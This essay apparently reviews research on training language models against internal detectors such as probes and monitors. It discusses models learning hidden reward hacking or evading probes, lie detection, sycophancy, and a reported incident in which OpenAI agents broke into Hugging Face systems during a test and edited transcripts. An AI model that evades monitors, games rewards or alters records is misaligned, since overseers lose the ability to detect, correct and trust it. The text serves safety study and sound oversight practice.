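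A held-out detector therefore needs regular checking, but the two kinds of damage are still not equal, because ordinary training does not steer a model specifically towards a detector's mistakes. Wong and colleagues showed how much this can matter by simulating monitors that started from the correct answers and changed some at random, which left no pattern of mistakes for a model to exploit. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

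Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, accepts the objection for standard language models, but in February 2026 he argued that it does not apply to every possible design. People feel distress when they believe that a faraway friend is suffering, so the brain's reward signal must depend on information from a learned model of the world. Yet people do not usually escape the distress by ceasing to believe that the friend is suffering. Byrnes thinks this is because beliefs and desires occupy different parts of the brain and learn in different ways, so the reward changes what people want but does not directly change the beliefs that triggered it.

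Current language models have no such separation, because gradient descent can adjust the same weights for both. Gradient routing might create one by sending the penalty only to weights that hold desires, but no one has shown that a language model has such weights. Byrnes also points out that even with this separation, if a model happens to try a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will make that plan more common. His argument therefore supports research into new designs more than it supports training today's models on a detector.

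Goodfire replies with its principle of changing what the loss rewards, so that the model gains nothing by working around a constraint. Its hallucination experiment relied instead on scoring with a frozen copy of the model, and Tom McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that learning to stop making false claims was easier than learning to fool the probe. The team never saw the model fool the probe, but longer training made its answers incoherent, so the experiment could not show whether the model would eventually have learned to do so.

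That experiment also put little pressure on the model to evade the probe, because nothing in the reward favoured false claims. In the programming task, by contrast, cheating earned the full reward. In the same interview, McGrath and Dan Balsam discussed what might happen if human raters preferred confident answers to correct ones, and agreed that testing this would be a good experiment. It would test the frozen copy more severely and be closer to how companies train chatbots.

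It is also uncertain whether updating the detector helps. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, concluded from the OpenAI study that training against a fixed monitor is likely to produce hidden cheating. Mowshowitz thinks a changing monitor would have much the same effect. The experiments on harmful requests count against his view, because attached training worked in them only when the probes were updated. Nanda still considers updating riskier than using a fixed probe, because the model may become hard for any probe to read.

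### Goodfire and its critics

When Goodfire announced intentional design, critics on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety, objected to the company's incentives as well as to the method. Goodfire had recently raised \$150 million at a valuation of \$1.25 billion. The critics doubted that it could justify that valuation without helping the largest AI companies train their models, either by selling to them or by being bought by one. A company that earns money by training on interpretability measurements may also be slow to report that such training damages the measurements.

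McGrath replied that the largest developers would make poor customers because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could copy the technique. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire instead works with organisations that have their own models or want to adapt open ones. Balsam added that the company also sells tools for monitoring models in use, so destroying monitorability would damage its own product. However, McGrath would not promise to refuse work from the leading developers, and said Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or a training method that had passed demanding safety tests.

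His answer was to use one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Goodfire suggests training with sparse autoencoders and other tools that need little compute, since training tools have to run constantly. For testing, developers could use slower tools that need more compute, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length or activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. The company admits that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent information. Training against one tool could therefore keep others that depend on the same assumptions from detecting problems, even if developers never used those others in training.

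Outsiders need to be able to check whether such a split works, but Goodfire has not published all of its methods. McGrath said in the interview that this was partly for commercial reasons and partly because a company exploring a possibly dangerous technique should be able to abandon it before everyone else has a copy. The second reason is sensible, but withholding the methods leaves outsiders dependent on the judgement of a company with a financial interest in the technique. Fel and colleagues have since released code with their paper, which makes their claims easier to test.

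### Three separate questions

People on both sides often argue as if one answer would settle whether to research these methods, whether to use them on frontier models (the most capable models), and whether to train on the last independent detector.

There is a strong case for training on detectors in research, and the OpenAI study is one of the best arguments for it. The study trained on a monitor in a controlled setting and produced the most cited warning against doing so, and Mowshowitz praised the researchers for it. Some of Goodfire's critics also want researchers to measure how large these effects are, because they worry that a method that seems to work will spread before anyone has checked what damage it does. Such studies are urgent if the method could spread quickly. Nanda thinks the complexity of frontier training will slow its adoption, but a critic estimated that adding a probe's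 score to reinforcement learning would take a few days of engineering.

Almost no one in this dispute supports using the methods on frontier models now. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that understanding is not yet good enough. Before considering it, he would want evidence from auditing games, in which investigators search for planted problems, that people can audit a treated model at least as well as an untreated one. Balsam advised against using the methods for now to make a model less deceptive, and accepted that doing so might never be appropriate. Nanda expects less harm from applying them to things like coding style, because damaging a probe for untidy code would not stop anyone from investigating deception.

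Training on a detector is hardest to defend when no other independent detector remains. If its readings then improve, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may have learned to escape detection, and the developer has no way to tell which. A better training method cannot solve this, because the developer would need another detector to check whether it worked.

### A decision rule

The arguments lead to a rule that a developer can apply to one unwanted behaviour at a time:

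1. *Look first for a behavioural fix in the data, the task or the reward.* OpenAI's researchers dealt with the early exits and skipped tests by blocking both loopholes directly. A fix of this kind is safer whenever a log or a simple test can confirm the behaviour, because it leaves the internal detectors unused.
2. *Find a way to check the result that does not depend on the detector.* Web searches can verify factual claims, and challenges to correct answers can reveal sycophancy. If the detector is the only evidence of the behaviour, as it may be for a hidden goal, keep it for testing.
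3. *Hold out a detector of a different kind.* It should use different data and, if possible, rest on different assumptions from the one in training. A second linear probe made from the same examples is a weak choice, because it will tend to make the same mistakes.
4. *Limit the pressure.* Prefer a detached score or a frozen copy to backpropagation through the probe, and use no more training than the independent check shows to be necessary. Keep a model with the same training but no detector penalty for comparison.
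5. *Decide in advance what a failed test will lead to.* If the held-out detector finds a problem, investigate the cause and return to a version from before the problem arose. Adding the detector to the loss would turn it into another training tool. Repeatedly retraining until it stops finding problems also selects for models that escape it, so keep a further detector in reserve for the final decision.

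Under this rule, a developer can train on a detector for the sycophancy that OLMo learned from its preference data, because the developer can check the result by challenging the model's answers and by fitting new probes. A company with one lie-detection probe and no other way to discover whether its model deceives people should not train on that probe, because it could not tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the probe.

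Anyone who publishes or sells a model trained this way should disclose which detectors affected it and how, including indirect effects, such as those from using a detector to choose a saved version or from fixing loopholes that a monitor had found. Auditors also need to know which detectors the developer held out, how many times it consulted each one, and how many versions failed before one passed. Auditors with access to the comparison model can test for themselves whether the training made problems harder to find.

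## What has been shown at scale

Most experiments on interpretability-guided training used models much smaller than the ones leading companies sell. Booth reported in TIME in November 2026 (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*) that Goodfire had tested its method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Booth does not explain the calculation. A frontier system would have nearly 10 trillion weights if the fraction is based on the largest model that Fel and colleagues shaped, which has 32 billion, or closer to 3 trillion if it is based on the 9-billion-weight model in the Countdown experiment. Companies rarely publish these sizes, so the fraction is only a rough guide.

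The experiments were also shorter than commercial training and shaped fewer concepts. The table lists the largest test of each main method.

| Method | Largest model tested | Stage and length of training | Concepts shaped at once | Repeated by an outside group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 answers | One | Yes, with mixed results |
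| Inoculation prompting | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Supervised fine-tuning, in one test on about 3,100 answers; also production reinforcement learning at Anthropic | One | Yes, with mixed results |
| Reward changes based on steering | 70 billion weights | DPO | One target at a time | Only within Goodfire |
| Reliance penalty | OLMo 3, 32 billion | DPO | One | None known |
| Detached probe score as reward | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 360 steps of reinforcement learning; up to 1,000 updates on an 8-billion-weight model | One | In part, on a 4-billion-weight model where most runs with the first probe still ended in cheating |
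| Attached probe loss | Llama 3, 8 billion | Fine-tuning; 400 updates in a long run on Mistral 7B | One | Yes, by Goodfire |
| Lie detector that labels preference data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | DPO or GRPO on about 65,000 questions | One | None known |
| Self-other overlap | CalmeRys, 78 billion | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | One | None known |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Pretraining on English Wikipedia | One topic | None known |
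| GRAM | 5 billion | Pretraining | Four topics | None known |
| Gradient routing against cheating | Qwen3, 32 billion | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning only at 8 billion | One | None known |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | Colour network with activations of four or five numbers | Training from scratch on 96,064 examples | One | None known |
| Steerling | 8 billion | Pretraining, with over a trillion annotated tokens | More than 33,000 | None known |

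No row combines a very large model, long training and many concepts. Steerling comes closest, but Guide Labs designed its whole architecture around named concepts, so its results provide little evidence about adding a penalty to an ordinary model. Inoculation prompting, which doesn't require access to activations, has been used in commercial models.

### What frontier developers say they do

In public, the leading developers mostly describe using internal signals to monitor or investigate a model. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails, which flag a possible problem before an answer reaches the user. The company also reads activations when it audits a model before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model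 is trained to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. This training changed the two copies but not the audited model. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude's activations represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked the findings with other methods.

Anthropic has since given this kind of work priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what a model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,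 and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants to improve white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. It also needs to explain past incidents, such as cyberattacks by its models on real systems, which often requires knowing what a model was computing when it acted.

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, an accurate internal monitor becomes more valuable, and it matters more not to damage it. Internal signals also become more attractive for training, because developers have fewer other ways to recognise a bad solution. Lindsey's reasons support keeping good detectors available, but do not by themselves support using them in the training loss.

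According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before it uses them in training. The company announced this along with a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next frontier model. A new penalty on activations would presumably count as such an advance, but the announcement does not include the criteria for passing the assessment.

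OpenAI describes a looser link between monitoring and training. Its *How we measure alignment* lists fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, all of which examine a model's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the company also tracks how often its models trigger misalignment flags and uses the results when deciding whether to continue or modify a run, which is an indirect form of training on the flags.

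Goodfire's tools may soon play a similar role at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. They include Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. If OpenAI changes a run because of what they find, an internal measurement will have influenced the training of a frontier model without any probe in the loss. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

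Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that ambitious reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues say they now work on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and choose the ones where their skills give them an advantage. Nanda and his teammate Josh Engels later co-wrote the study in which a 4-billion-parameter model was rewarded for not triggering a probe that detects cheating. That study and Nanda's essay in favour of such research show interest in training on internals, but they aren't evidence that Google trains Gemini this way.

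Even monitoring has far to go, as the best-documented failure of 2026 shows. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, but could not run the main model involved. The agents had made small successful edits to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger Henry (2026) searched the METR and OpenAI reports and found no mention of activations. Henry also quotes the DeepMind team's judgement that most existing interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models acting over long periods in complex environments. Developers would most want an internal signal during training under those conditions.

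A company could train on internal scores without announcing it, so these statements show only what developers have chosen to publish.

### The claim that larger models are easier to read

Goodfire expects model size to help. Fel told Booth that the company is betting that the larger the model, "the cleaner the representation," and Fel and colleagues cite several studies in support. However, a concept that is easier to detect is not necessarily easier to train against. The lie detectors that Cundy and Gleave trained became more accurate as models grew, but larger models did not become clearly more honest when trained with them.

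Nick Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, made a much broader claim in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. He and his colleagues examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimate, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

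Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things start by detecting one idea and then add related ones. In one example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who looked only at the end result would see an arbitrary mixture. Many researchers had instead explained such neurons by superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because the concepts rarely occur together.

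The headline figure overstates the improvement over earlier work. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is how strictly he judged what counts as one meaning. Mowshowitz notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and he considers the work valuable but overstated in places.

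Nanda's more basic objection is that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee understanding all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with another harmless-looking neuron. Dean Ball of OpenAI was very enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay, but he warned in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons and wrong about the implications.

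Even a correct estimate would help less with shaping than it seems to. Cammarata thinks "deception" is only a first approximation, and that the parts of a model that produce deceptive behaviour probably have finer structure that matters for safety. He expects bigger models to learn narrower neurons, so a developer might have to find and penalise hundreds of precise components instead of the one broad direction in a smaller model, and missing a few could leave the behaviour intact. His figures also describe models that nobody had trained against their own representations, and a clean representation may not stay clean under such training.

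### What could change in a larger run

Longer training gives a model more chances to learn a way around a constraint. Some problems in the smaller experiments, such as the useless answers that the harmlessness reward produced, appeared only after hundreds of updates. A test that stops after 50 updates cannot rule out such problems in a run of many thousands.

Longer answers cause a separate difficulty for penalties that use the highest probe score of any token. If the probe wrongly flags a harmless token with probability $p$, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of $T$ tokens is

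$$1-(1-p)^T$$

A probe that wrongly flags one token in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of flagging an honest run of 1,000 tokens at least once, and a 63% chance for a run of 100,000. Mistakes tend to cluster, which lowers the second figure. Still, an honest agent that works for hours would receive more penalties than one that gives up early, so training could teach it to stop sooner. Developers would need to calibrate the probe on runs as long as those in training.

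A larger model also has more places to represent a concept. The DINOv2 network in the Waterbirds experiment ends in an activation of 384 numbers, so a penalty on one direction leaves 383 dimensions unpenalized. Large language models have thousands of numbers in each activation and many more layers. These extra dimensions and layers matter most on difficult tasks, where the intended solution may be harder to find than a way around the penalty. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may also circumvent the penalty in ways not seen in their experiments.

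Booth notes that Goodfire's technique can act only on internal patterns that researchers have already catalogued, so it cannot target harms that nobody has identified. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told him that the method could be a breakthrough, but that its practical use depends partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting these patterns. Fel and colleagues reduced that effort in their X-ray experiment by using Claude to select features, but Claude still needed a set of features to choose from.

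Each additional concept also needs its own penalty strength. A short search was enough for sycophancy alone, but with ten concepts and three candidate strengths for each, testing every combination would take $3^{10}=59{,}049$ runs. Developers would have to set most strengths by a method that needs fewer runs. Concepts with overlapping directions could also interfere with one another, as the formatting habits did in the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues.

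### The compute cost of scoring

A linear probe takes very little computation to run on activations the model has already computed. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token in a model with $N$ weights, and backpropagation takes about $4N$. A forward pass through a model with 8 billion weights therefore takes about 16 billion operations per token, while a probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000.

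Scoring with a frozen copy takes more compute. In reinforcement learning, generating a token and then training on it takes roughly $2N+6N=8N$ operations, so a frozen copy of the same size adds $2N$, or a quarter. Training time would probably grow by less than a quarter, since a model can process a finished answer much faster than it can generate one. If the run already limits drift from the starting model, it makes this extra pass anyway, and the probe can use the same activations. Memory is a harder constraint, because a frozen copy of a 10-trillion-weight model takes up 10 terabytes at one byte per weight.

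Other steps scale less well. Penalties that contain a gradient need a second round of backpropagation. Anthropic's written descriptions of activations require further copies of the whole model, so they are better suited to occasional audits than to scoring every token. Labeling data for a probe can also take more resources than training the probe, as it did for the hallucination probes, whose labels required web searches.

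### Who produced the evidence

Goodfire wrote the paper behind the reliance penalty without outside co-authors, and it rents interpretability tools to other AI companies. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, told Booth that "the more people are doing interpretability, the more people will use our platform." Goodfire's separate study of reward-hacking probes is not an independent check, because 15 of its 18 authors also worked on the shaping paper. The company also has a commercial interest in its role at OpenAI, where it will assess training runs with the kind of tool it sells. Guide Labs also tested its own product. TIME, which received exclusive early access to Goodfire's paper, disclosed that its owner runs Salesforce, a Goodfire investor.

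Goodfire has a commercial interest in its methods, but it has published several results that count against them, including the damage that attached scoring does to the original probe. Tests by other groups have been less favourable than Goodfire's own, notably the reinforcement learning experiments by Kaczér and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues. Either bias or differences in models and tasks could explain this.

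The reliance penalty most needs an outside test, because it gave the best results on sycophancy and the paper appeared only in November 2026. Another group could use the released code to repeat the experiment on models outside the OLMo family, with sycophancy tests that Goodfire did not design.
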